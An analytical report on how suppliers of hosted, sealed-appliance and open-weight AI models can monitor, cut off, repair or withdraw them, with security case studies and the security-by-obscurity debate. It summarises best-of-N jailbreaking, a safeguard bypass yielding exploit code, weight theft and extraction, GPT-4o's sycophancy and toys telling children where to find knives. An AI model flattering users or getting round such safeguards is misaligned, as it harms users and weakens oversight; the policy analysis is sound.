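The provider of a hosted API can watch how customers use its model, cut them off, repair the model and withdraw it, all without their consent. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all four powers when it publishes the weights. Sealed appliances fall in between, and the supplier's powers depend mostly on whether the machine stays connected to it. A supplier can usually repair or withdraw the model in a connected appliance, but needs the customer's help to do either on an air-gapped one. The supplier normally can't see misuse on either kind, because customers buy these machines to keep their data private.

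| Power | Hosted API | Connected sealed appliance | Air-gapped sealed appliance | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See harmful use | Provider, unless it has agreed not to store prompts | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Cut off a user | Provider, by closing the account | Customer for one user, supplier for the whole machine | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Correct a fault | Provider, for everyone at once | Supplier, remotely | Supplier prepares the fix, customer installs it or lets the supplier in | Developer can publish a fix, but users may ignore it |
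| Withdraw the model | Provider, within hours | Supplier, by no longer approving the machine | Supplier, only if the customer cooperates | Nobody |

### The four powers in practice

By default, OpenAI logs API use to detect abuse and keeps the logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. If it finds abuse, it can close the account. But one account may serve a company with thousands of employees, and OpenAI may not know which of them sent a harmful request. When OpenAI lets a customer keep prompts out of the logs, it makes that customer responsible for policing its own users.

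Google Cloud says the customer decides which staff accounts can send prompts to its connected Gemini appliance. The appliance depends on a regular attestation heartbeat, so Google could presumably shut down the whole machine by refusing to approve it, but in a hospital that would cut off every doctor because one misused the system. Google also manages the software, which should let it replace a faulty model or filter remotely.

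The supplier of an air-gapped appliance has to send each fix on a portable drive or a replacement server, and the customer can refuse it. The supplier could issue keys that expire, so that the model stops unless the customer obtains a new key. This would give the supplier a slow way to recall the model, but it might also cut off an honest customer who missed the renewal date.

Developers of open-weight models can still publish corrected versions, but Tse and colleagues point out that these help only if the people running the model adopt them, and someone who wants to keep the fault won't. The researchers also suggest indirect ways to watch for misuse, such as studying abuse of similar hosted models and tracking altered copies on public websites. These methods can reveal that a kind of misuse exists but rarely identify the person responsible.

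A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step it cannot reverse. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, and Z.AI then offered it through an API before publishing the weights. Z.AI could still have repaired or withdrawn the model during those stages. After publication, a company that hosts an open model can monitor its own customers, but a customer it bans can download the weights and keep using the model.

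### What the privacy promise costs

Nvidia promises customers of its confidential-computing design that "the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs". The customer also decides what operational data anyone may log or keep. This appeals to a bank with confidential client files, but it means the model's developer cannot see misuse.

Filters can still block individual requests without storing them, but they can miss misuse that is spread across many requests. For example, best-of-N jailbreaking sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists this technique, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as a reason for keeping prompts.

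Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, even for business customers whose data it had not kept before. Its staff could read them only through a controlled process, usually after an automated system had flagged something.

Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped it.

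Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan the data for patterns, including stolen passwords and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send alerts to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to review the alerts. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to release it gradually from autumn 2026.

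OpenAI had announced a similar system in August, but kept more power for itself. When its automated monitor finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer. If the customer appeals, it can share the prompts with OpenAI.

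Privacy and enforcement are therefore partly compatible. OpenAI can act on a two-word warning because the model runs on its own servers, where the company can stop it from answering. OpenAI can also require a specific customer to accept storage and human review of suspicious prompts while it investigates a severe risk. But it promises written notice first, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

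Anthropic keeps similar powers. Some customers can use its newest models without data retention until the new system is ready, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that filters and enforcement still apply and that the company can withdraw the privilege after misuse. In November 2026, the same page listed Claude Fable 5.2 only on hosted services. Anthropic's monitoring rules apply wherever it offers the model, so an on-premises version would need either an exemption or a monitor inside the customer's building.

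### Who could watch instead?

The customer could watch for misuse in the supplier's place. A hospital's security team knows far better than a distant supplier which requests are normal for a pharmacist. But the hospital's logs are of little use if its management is behind the misuse, because the staff who read them would have to report their own bosses. An administrator could also delete the logs or never switch them on.

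The customer can't remove filters inside the sealed virtual machine, but can keep trying to get past them. The supplier could make the filter count refusals and lock the machine after too many, but would have to decide how many to allow a customer such as a toxicology laboratory, whose legitimate work may trigger refusals.

The machine could also send the supplier summary reports, perhaps a monthly count of flagged requests in each category. If the reports leave through the customer's network, the customer can block them. A rise in flagged requests might prompt an honest customer to investigate. If a dishonest customer blamed the rise on false alarms, the supplier would have to read the prompts to check.

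None of these arrangements constrains a customer who misuses the system, because each leaves the customer in control of the evidence or the response. A connected appliance could do better by combining them. A monitor inside the protected virtual machine could attach a signed misuse report to each heartbeat, and the supplier could stop approving the machine if a report was missing or described serious enough misuse. This would resemble OpenAI's hosted system. It would still miss a customer who spread a harmful project across several appliances, unless the supplier combined their reports, and it would not work on an air-gapped machine.

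With such a design, the customer would also be buying a system that reports to its supplier. A law firm might accept that its supplier learns "possible fraud, high severity", or it might regard even that as a breach of its clients' confidence. Nvidia's blueprint lets the customer choose, which makes commercial sense, but customers with the most to hide are the least likely to agree to the reporting.

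### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

OpenAI has released one model whose fault it could reverse and another that it can't take back. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
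|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its hidden instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It recognised the fault only after two days of watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. Its ability to repair the model was useful because it could also monitor how the model was used. The supplier of an air-gapped appliance would have had to wait for customers to complain, and people often don't complain about flattery.

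Three months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who draw the comparison with GPT-4o, put downloads of the larger model at over 3 million a month. Removing it from the main download site would make it harder to find but wouldn't affect existing copies. OpenAI therefore had to test for harmful fine-tuning before release.

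The GPT-4o case also shows a disadvantage of central control. OpenAI delivered the update to everyone in two days, through the same channel that later let it undo the update in a day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. A clinic with its own copy of an open model, or an appliance whose updates it could test first, would have kept the old version until it chose to update.

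### Three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. The closely related models had come out on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

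The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce".

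Anthropic showed impressive control over its model. Within hours, it withdrew a model used around the world, and 19 days later it brought the model back with a new filter for every user. With an air-gapped appliance, the supplier would have had to ask each customer to stop using the model and then deliver the filter to every site.

The safety benefit of the shutdown is less certain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, whose predecessor anyone can download. All the models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, but if its tests were right, the shutdown took a useful tool from a great many people while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

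It also exposed a gap in the law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has great power over advanced AI but no coherent legal rules for when to use it. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe models if the process is transparent and set out in statute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

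### Zittrain's tethered appliances

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain described this problem in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He used the term "tethered appliance" for a device that its maker can change remotely after selling it, but its owner can't. He contrasted it with a "generative" technology such as the personal computer, which anyone can program for purposes its maker never imagined.

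Zittrain accepted that tethered appliances could be safer, and he expected viruses and other malicious software to drive people towards them. But he worried that governments and courts would also be able to use a maker's control over its devices. In one of his examples, a jury found in 2006 that EchoStar's digital video recorders infringed a patent owned by its rival TiVo, and a Texas court ordered EchoStar to switch off the recording function in most of the machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order. Nobody could have carried out such an order on ordinary video recorders without going from house to house.

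The Fable 5 shutdown fits his account closely, because one letter to one company was enough to stop the model everywhere. The same kind of order could stop a connected sealed appliance, even one owned by a foreign hospital that had done nothing wrong. An air-gapped appliance or a downloaded model would have kept working, which would protect the hospital from an unjustified order but would also let someone misusing the system continue despite a justified one.

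Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst and persistent critic of Zittrain, replied that Zittrain had exaggerated the danger. He argued that open and closed devices were thriving side by side, and that people could reasonably choose a simple, secure product over one they could reprogram. He also noted that the iPhone, one of Zittrain's main examples of a closed device, soon had a store full of programs by outside developers.

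Thierer's reply partly holds for AI. A customer who owns the server can switch to an open model that is only a few months behind, so a supplier that abused its control would risk losing customers. But competition gives less protection against a government, which can send the same order to every supplier in its territory. The success of Apple's store showed that a tethered device could support a lot of invention, but it didn't show that the device's owner had become independent, because Apple still controlled the store.

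### Updates and the end of support

An attacker who takes over the supplier's signing and delivery systems can send a malicious update that every connected appliance will accept as genuine. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it. Air-gapped sites receive updates later, which gives them time to hear a warning about a malicious one but also delays genuine repairs. Many owners of connected devices also leave repairs uninstalled.

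A supplier can reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve each release and sending it to a few machines first. It could also let customers delay an update for a short, fixed period. This would give a hospital time to test a new model before doctors rely on it, and the time limit would stop a misuser from putting off the fix for a known jailbreak indefinitely.

Dependence on the supplier is most obvious when support ends. In 2016 Nest, a sister company of Google, shut down the servers behind Revolv, a $300 device that controlled home lights and locks, and the devices stopped working. A connected AI appliance that needs its supplier's approval to run would fail in the same way if the supplier went bankrupt or dropped the product. The buyer would keep an expensive server but lose the model that its staff and software depended on.

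If the supplier stopped maintaining an air-gapped appliance, the appliance would keep running, but its filters would no longer improve and nobody would repair its flaws. The customer couldn't hire another company to maintain it, because the seal would keep that company out too. A contract could require the supplier to deposit its source code and signing keys with a third party who would take over maintenance. But that third party could also alter the safeguards, so the supplier would have to trust it as much as its own engineers.

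## How secure have sealed appliances been in practice?

The security records of sealed devices vary widely. Attackers regularly break into firewalls and VPN gateways, the devices most similar to a sealed AI server. Payment-card chips and recent game consoles have held up far better, even though anyone can take one home and spend years trying to break into it. Their designers assumed from the start that the person holding the device might be the attacker, an assumption that makers of network appliances rarely make.

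### Firewalls and VPN gateways

A firewall decides which traffic may enter an organisation's network, and a VPN (virtual private network) gateway lets staff connect to it from outside. Security specialists call both edge devices because they sit between the organisation and the internet. Most commercial versions are sealed, and their owners see only a settings page.

The telecoms company Verizon collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police forces around the world. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows a sharp rise in attacks on edge devices, and the 2026 edition shows another on a broader measure that includes routers and telephone equipment. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* covers break-ins that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026) counts the flaws that attackers used, not the resulting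 breaches.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 | 1,930 breaches in which attackers exploited a software flaw | 22% involved a VPN or other edge device, up from 3% |
| Verizon, 2026 | 20,862 breaches in which the type of target was known | 5% involved network devices, up from 1.5% |
| Mandiant | Break-ins investigated in 2025 | 32% began with an exploited flaw, in any kind of product |
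| VulnCheck | 181 edge-device flaws exploited in 2025 | 42.5% affected devices that had lost support or probably had; 53% affected supported ones |

The 22% represents about 425 of the 12,195 breaches in the report, so it is not a share of all breaches. It may be too low, because Verizon counted some attacks that used flaws in firewalls' management pages as attacks on web applications. The 2025 report's figure for network devices was much smaller than 1.5%, apparently because Verizon only later moved remote-access equipment into that category.

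VulnCheck's total includes many cheap home routers, which have little in common with a bank's firewall. But all seven flaws it linked to ransomware were in business equipment from Fortinet, SonicWall, Ivanti and Citrix.

### Inside an Ivanti gateway

Ivanti, an American software company, sells a VPN gateway once known as Pulse Secure. In December 2023 a state-backed hacking group began exploiting flaws in it that Ivanti didn't know about. Ivanti disclosed two of them on 10 January 2024 and offered a temporary workaround, but the first patches didn't arrive until 31 January. By then several other groups were attacking the gateways. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to disconnect theirs by 2 February. Attackers also got into two of CISA's own systems through Ivanti products.

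Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware (the software built into a device), describes what the device contained in *Flatlined*. Its researchers first tried to examine a trial version, but Ivanti had encrypted it. So they used a published exploit to break into a gateway in their own laboratory and copied the decrypted files, which they found far easier than they had expected. The encryption delayed people who wanted to check the product but did not stop the hackers, much as one would expect from Kerckhoffs's principle.

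| Component | Version | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | CentOS 6.4 | Released in 2013; support ended in November 2020 |
| Linux kernel | 2.6.32 | Support ended in February 2016 |
| Encryption library | OpenSSL 1.0.2n | December 2017 |
| Python | 2.6.6 | August 2010 |
| Perl, the language of most of the user interface | 5.6.1 | April 2001 |

A component with an old version number may have had some of its flaws fixed. Ivanti had repaired at least one famous flaw, Shellshock, in an old component, and Eclypsium found no hidden passwords or secret accounts. But few customers would knowingly have put an operating system that had been unsupported for three years on the edge of their network.

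Ivanti told worried customers to run its Integrity Checking Tool, which compares the files on the device with a list of approved fingerprints. Eclypsium found that the tool skipped more than a dozen directories, including a storage area that survives restarts. When Eclypsium put a well-known hacking tool there, the check didn't detect it. Eclypsium also compared versions of the checker from 2021 to 2024 and found that the main change was that it skipped more files and folders, probably because customers had complained of false alarms.

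A clean result could therefore mislead a careful customer. An attacker might break in, store stolen files in the unchecked area and lose access when the customer installed the patch. The customer would run the tool and see no problem, and the attacker could collect the files after finding another way in. Eclypsium had not worked out whether malicious software could also start by itself after a reboot undetected, which would probably require changing files that the tool did check.

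CISA reached a similar view in February 2024. It reported that Ivanti's checkers had failed to detect break-ins, and that in its own tests an attacker could keep control of a device even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no real case in which an attacker had done this after the customer installed the updates and reset the device as instructed. That may be true, but customers had few independent ways to check, because Ivanti let them examine the device only with its own tools.

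### How the seal made things worse

The Ivanti customers couldn't see that their gateway contained obsolete software. A supplier can disclose this without unsealing the product by publishing a list of its components and their versions, known as a software bill of materials. Eclypsium reports that large customers increasingly demand one. A buyer of a sealed AI appliance could demand one for the operating system and the program that runs the model, and the supplier could still keep the weights secret.

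Customers also can't run the software on most edge devices that companies normally use to report suspicious behaviour on laptops and servers. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that these devices have little storage, so investigators often find few traces of an intruder. In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers lasting access to such devices, the intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder, they could no longer tell how it had got in. Some of that delay is because spies try harder than other criminals to stay hidden.

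Customers' lack of access matters less if someone gives them tools to inspect the appliance. In 2025 attackers exploited new flaws in Cisco firewalls, and CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* required federal agencies to collect evidence from the devices using procedures and tools that CISA provided. An AI supplier could deliver similar tools with its appliance, but it would have to keep them from exposing the model's weights, which is harder than protecting a firewall's settings.

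Customers also have to wait for the vendor to repair a flaw. Kutscher estimates that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the patch. Users of open-source software face this gap too, but a skilled user can switch off the faulty component or write a repair. Ivanti's customers could apply the workaround, unplug the gateway or keep running it without a patch.

Dependence on one supplier also gives attackers a single place to look for flaws. In October 2025 F5, which makes appliances that manage network traffic, disclosed that a state-backed group had stolen some of its source code and details of unfixed flaws. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) repeats CISA's warning that the group could use this information to attack F5's customers, steal the passwords stored in their devices and move through their networks.

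### When support ends

On 5 February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines these as devices whose maker no longer monitors them for defects or supplies patches. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to list theirs. They have a year to replace any whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove all the unsupported devices they identified. Within two years they must also have a permanent system for spotting devices whose support is about to end. CISA tracks which agencies miss deadlines but can't fine them.

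When a vendor stops supporting a sealed appliance, the owner usually has to replace it because they can't install a newer operating system. A replacement firewall may cost a few thousand dollars, but an AI server with eight graphics processors costs far more. The owner might be able to reuse the old server to run an open model.

VulnCheck's figures only partly support the directive. Unsupported devices accounted for a large share of the exploited flaws, but VulnCheck doesn't know how many such devices are in use, so we can't tell from that share how much riskier they are. Slightly more than half of the flaws affected supported products, and replacing unsupported devices would not remove those.

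### Is sealing to blame?

These figures don't show that sealing makes a device insecure. A VPN gateway has to accept connections from the internet, and whoever controls it can often reach everything behind it, so an open-source gateway in the same position would attract the same attackers. Commercial appliances are also very common, so they would appear in many breaches even if they were no weaker than the alternatives.

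The figures on patching suggest that customers were not especially careless with them. GreyNoise (2025), a company that tracks attacks across the internet, compared Verizon's results for edge devices with those for all the flaws that CISA lists as exploited:

| | Edge devices | All listed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fully repaired | 54% | 38% |
| Median time to full repair | 32 days | 38 days |
| Median time from disclosure to mass exploitation | 0 days | 5 days |

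So customers repaired edge devices more often and sooner than other products, but attackers were faster. The last row is based on only 17 edge-device flaws. The next year's results were worse: customers fully repaired 26% of all listed flaws, and the median time was 43 days. Verizon presents this as a rise from 32 days, but its 2025 report gave 32 days for edge devices and 38 for all listed flaws, so the slowdown may have been smaller than Verizon's comparison suggests.

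A better test would compare the number of break-ins with the number of devices in use. Insurers can do this because they know what equipment their customers have. The cyber insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that businesses with Cisco's ASA firewalls exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023 as businesses without them. This figure is more worrying than a share of breaches, but it compares businesses that have a sealed firewall with businesses that may have no such device. A study would have to compare sealed and open gateways that do the same job for similar companies to isolate the effect of sealing.

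In the 2025 attacks on Cisco firewalls, the attackers altered the start-up code of some older models so that their access survived reboots and software upgrades. Cisco said it had seen this only on models built before it introduced Secure Boot, which checks the start-up code before running it, and that it had no evidence of successful attacks on models with that protection. The better-sealed devices seem to have done better, although the newer models also differ in other ways and Cisco's account is not independent evidence.

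Many sealed AI appliances would also be less exposed than a VPN gateway. An air-gapped server accepts no connections from the internet, and a hospital with a connected server has no reason to let strangers send it prompts. An attacker would usually have to get into the hospital's network first. The record of edge devices is therefore a poor guide to how often outsiders would break into AI appliances, though it suggests that a break-in could go unnoticed for a long time.

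### Payment cards, key vaults and game consoles

The chip in a payment card is a sealed computer that banks issue by the billion, including to criminals. It holds a secret key and uses it to produce a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one purchase can't reuse the code. Visa reported that counterfeit-card fraud at American shops that had installed chip readers fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. The drop was partly due to how insecure the older magnetic stripe was, since anyone could copy it, and many fraudsters moved to online fraud.

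The chips in payment cards have resisted attack better than the system around them. In 2010 researchers at Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. They placed a device between the card and the shop's terminal that signalled to the terminal that the PIN was correct. A French gang later used the same method to commit fraud. Neither attack required extracting the key from the chip.

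Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that store keys and use them on request. The better ones erase the keys at once if their sensors detect drilling, unusual temperatures or an opened case. Independent laboratories test the modules against a published US government standard, so buyers don't have to rely on the maker's claims. But in 2019 two researchers at Ledger, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, showed they could take over one leading brand's module and read all its secrets by sending it malformed commands, without touching the case. The maker issued a fix.

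Game consoles may be the closest comparison, because the customer owns the machine, has it at home and may want to copy what it protects. Microsoft's engineers designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that the owner would attack it. They trusted the main chip and treated almost everything outside it, including the hard drive, as hostile. Its main protections withstood public attack for more than a decade. Microsoft can also penalize tampering by banning a modified console from online play.

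Nintendo's Switch did worse. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of its Nvidia chip. Nobody can change that code after the chip leaves the factory, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles. Owners of the millions of consoles already sold could still exploit it.

| Device | Does it face attack from the internet? | What will it do for a user? | Did the designers treat the holder as an attacker? | What does breaking one give the attacker? |
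|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | Constantly | Many network jobs | Rarely | A way into one organisation |
| Payment-card chip | No | A few fixed operations | Yes | One card's key |
| Hardware security module | Rarely | A few fixed operations | Yes | One organisation's keys |
| Xbox One | Sometimes | Run approved programs | Yes | Games that every console can play |
| Sealed AI server | Usually not directly | Answer almost any prompt | Only in part | Weights that every customer's server holds |

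The AI server does better than the VPN gateway in the first column but worse than the other devices in the last. Someone who spends $50,000 extracting the key from a payment card can rob one account, and the bank can cancel the card. The same money spent on an AI server could yield the whole model's weights, which nobody can revoke once they are stolen.

Tamper protection is also harder to build for an AI server than for a hardware security module. The module can fit inside a casing full of sensors because it is small and doesn't get very hot. An AI server is large and hot, so it needs a lot of cooling air, and technicians have to be able to replace its parts. Its processors lack the defences that a games console has against its owner, because Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope. A supplier could copy some of the console makers' methods, but the most important ones have to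 be built into the chip, which only the chipmakers could do.

### AI toys and gadgets

Consumers already buy AI products that they can use out of the box but can't reprogram. The most troubling failures have involved toys. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published tests of several talking toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singaporean company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. Kumma told the testers where to find knives and pills, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as a conversation went on. The next month NBC News reported that another toy, Miiloo, had explained how to sharpen a knife.

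Nobody had tampered with these toys. The manufacturers had used general models without making sure that they kept to subjects suitable for children, and parents couldn't add their own filters. The model behind Kumma ran on a remote server, so OpenAI was able to cut off FoloToy's access within days. If the model had run inside the bear, the bears already sold would have kept talking. FoloToy also took the bear off sale, but was selling it again about a week later after what it called a safety review.

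The connection also creates a risk. In January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a website run by Bondu, a maker of talking stuffed animals, and read roughly 50,000 of the toys' conversations with children. The records included names and birth dates. Bondu closed the site within minutes of hearing from them and restored it the next day with proper access controls. Sealing the toy could not have prevented this, because the conversations were stored on the company's computers.

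In September 2025 researchers showed that several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree used the same built-in encryption key to protect their Bluetooth set-up. Anyone who learned the key could take complete control of a nearby robot, and an infected robot could attack others within range. With a separate key for each robot, as in payment cards, learning one robot's key would not have given access to the others.

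Journalists, campaigners and researchers found these cases by looking for problems, so they can't be used to estimate what share of AI toys and gadgets is unsafe. But they show that some manufacturers sold products without doing basic checks that an outsider could do in an afternoon.

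## Does the objection to security by obscurity apply to closed weights and APIs?

The objection applies strongly to an appliance's software and safeguard design, partly to model weights, and hardly at all to cryptographic keys. Critics of obscurity accept that every secure system needs some secrets. They object to systems that become unsafe when an attacker learns how they work, especially if nobody can replace the secret after it leaks. Weights fall in between because a supplier has to keep them secret to control its model but can't replace them after a leak the way it could replace a password.

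### From Kerckhoffs to the open-design principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system itself should not need to be secret, so that its capture by the enemy would cause no trouble. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect. A system that many people used was hard to keep secret, but a key could be memorised and easily changed. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

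The mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because an enemy will probably work the system out. The security researcher Steven Bellovin repeated a remark by a former US government official, whose colleagues assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. The supplier of a sealed appliance could likewise reasonably assume that one of its first customers is a front company working for an adversary.

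In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems in general, in a list of design principles that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*. Under their open-design principle, protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of the design. Reviewers can then study the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical customers can check that the system meets their needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

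"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the main reply in a footnote. Some people, especially those used to military security, agreed that a system shouldn't depend on a secret design but still wanted to keep the design secret, because an attacker would then have to spend more and run a greater risk of detection. A supplier can do both by designing an appliance to stay secure even if its design becomes known, while still not publishing everything about it.

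### Anderson's model

Large programs contain many undiscovered flaws, and publishing the source code makes them easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under certain assumptions, both sides gain equally.

The argument starts from the way testers find flaws. Suppose that random tests trigger flaw number i at a rate Eᵢ. After t tests, the chance that nobody has found it is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers therefore find the common flaws early, and the rare ones remain. If we add up the remaining flaws, weighting each by how often it causes a failure, the total over a wide range of t is roughly

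E ≈ K / t

where E is the chance that the next test causes a security failure, t is the amount of testing so far, and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

If withholding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, attackers find flaws λ times more slowly. But if testers also lack the source code, their t hours are equivalent to only t/λ hours of open testing, so they leave more flaws behind. The two effects cancel, and E is still K/t.

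For example, let K be 1, let testers spend 10,000 hours on a program, and let closure make flaws five times harder to find:

| | Everyone has the source code | Neither testers nor attackers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equivalent hours of testing with source code | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Average time for an attacker to find a flaw | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Average time if the attacker obtains the source code | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

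The last row goes beyond Anderson's example but follows from the same formula. If the attacker later obtains the code, the system is less secure than closed testing suggested.

A supplier's own engineers normally have the source code, so if they had done all 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker without the code would need 50,000 hours to find a flaw. Anderson expects this advantage to disappear quickly in a popular product, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than the engineers did. But a sealed AI appliance may have only a few hundred customers, so the advantage could last. In this example, publishing the code would slow an outside attacker only if it led to more than 40,000 extra hours of useful testing, which a small supplier might not get. Any outside testing would still help against an attacker who obtains the code anyway.

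### What tips the balance

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) sets out the theorem's assumptions. The system must have enough flaws for statistical methods to apply, and the flaws must be independent and similarly distributed. People must find them at random, and the maintainer must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he wanted the theorem to draw attention to how they differ from the ideal.

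Slow repairs give attackers more time to exploit a published flaw. An attacker can read about a flaw in an air-gapped appliance's software the day a researcher publishes it, while the customer may wait weeks for a portable drive with the fix. Secrecy seems useful here, but it also lets a supplier delay the repair. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

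An obscure system can fail suddenly if its flaws are related. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Discovering a universal jailbreak may have a similar effect on a model's safeguards.

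Attackers also have an advantage that neither openness nor secrecy removes. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find by chance. An attacker needs only one and should find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these included the attacker's flaw would be about one in a thousand.

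### Four secrets in one box

Anderson's model deals with flaws in software, but a sealed appliance also contains other kinds of secrets. To judge each secret, it helps to ask whether the supplier can replace it after a leak and whether safety depends on it alone.

| Secret | Can the supplier replace it? | Does safety depend on it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic keys | Usually, though too late if a thief has already used them | Largely, and by design |
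| Weights | No, it can only release a different model | Largely, because a thief can remove refusals and leave the filters behind |
| Safeguard design | Yes, quickly on a hosted API and slowly on an air-gapped machine | It shouldn't |
| Appliance software | Yes, with an update | It shouldn't |

Keys are the secrets that Kerckhoffs meant people to keep. If the key to an encrypted model leaks before anyone uses it to decrypt the model, the supplier can encrypt the model again with a new key, but a thief who kept the old file can still open it with the old key. The keys that sign attestation reports are harder to replace because they derive from secrets built into the processor. Even if a signing key were replaced, the attacks of 2025 could presumably recover the new one from the same chip.

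Weights resemble a cryptographic key because the rest of the system exists to guard them, and whoever has them controls a copy of the model. They also resemble the message that a key protects, which nobody can make secret again after the enemy has read it. Kerckhoffs expected a battlefield message to matter for a few hours, while the weights of a leading model matter for months, at least until open models catch up.

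By Kerckhoffs's standard, a safety plan that depends so heavily on one irreplaceable secret is weak. Publishing the weights wouldn't strengthen it, because everyone would then have what a thief could get from a leak. It would be better to plan for a leak, for instance by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can learn something about a model's weights from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary API for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The final layer is a relatively small part of a model, but nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a commercial language model this way.

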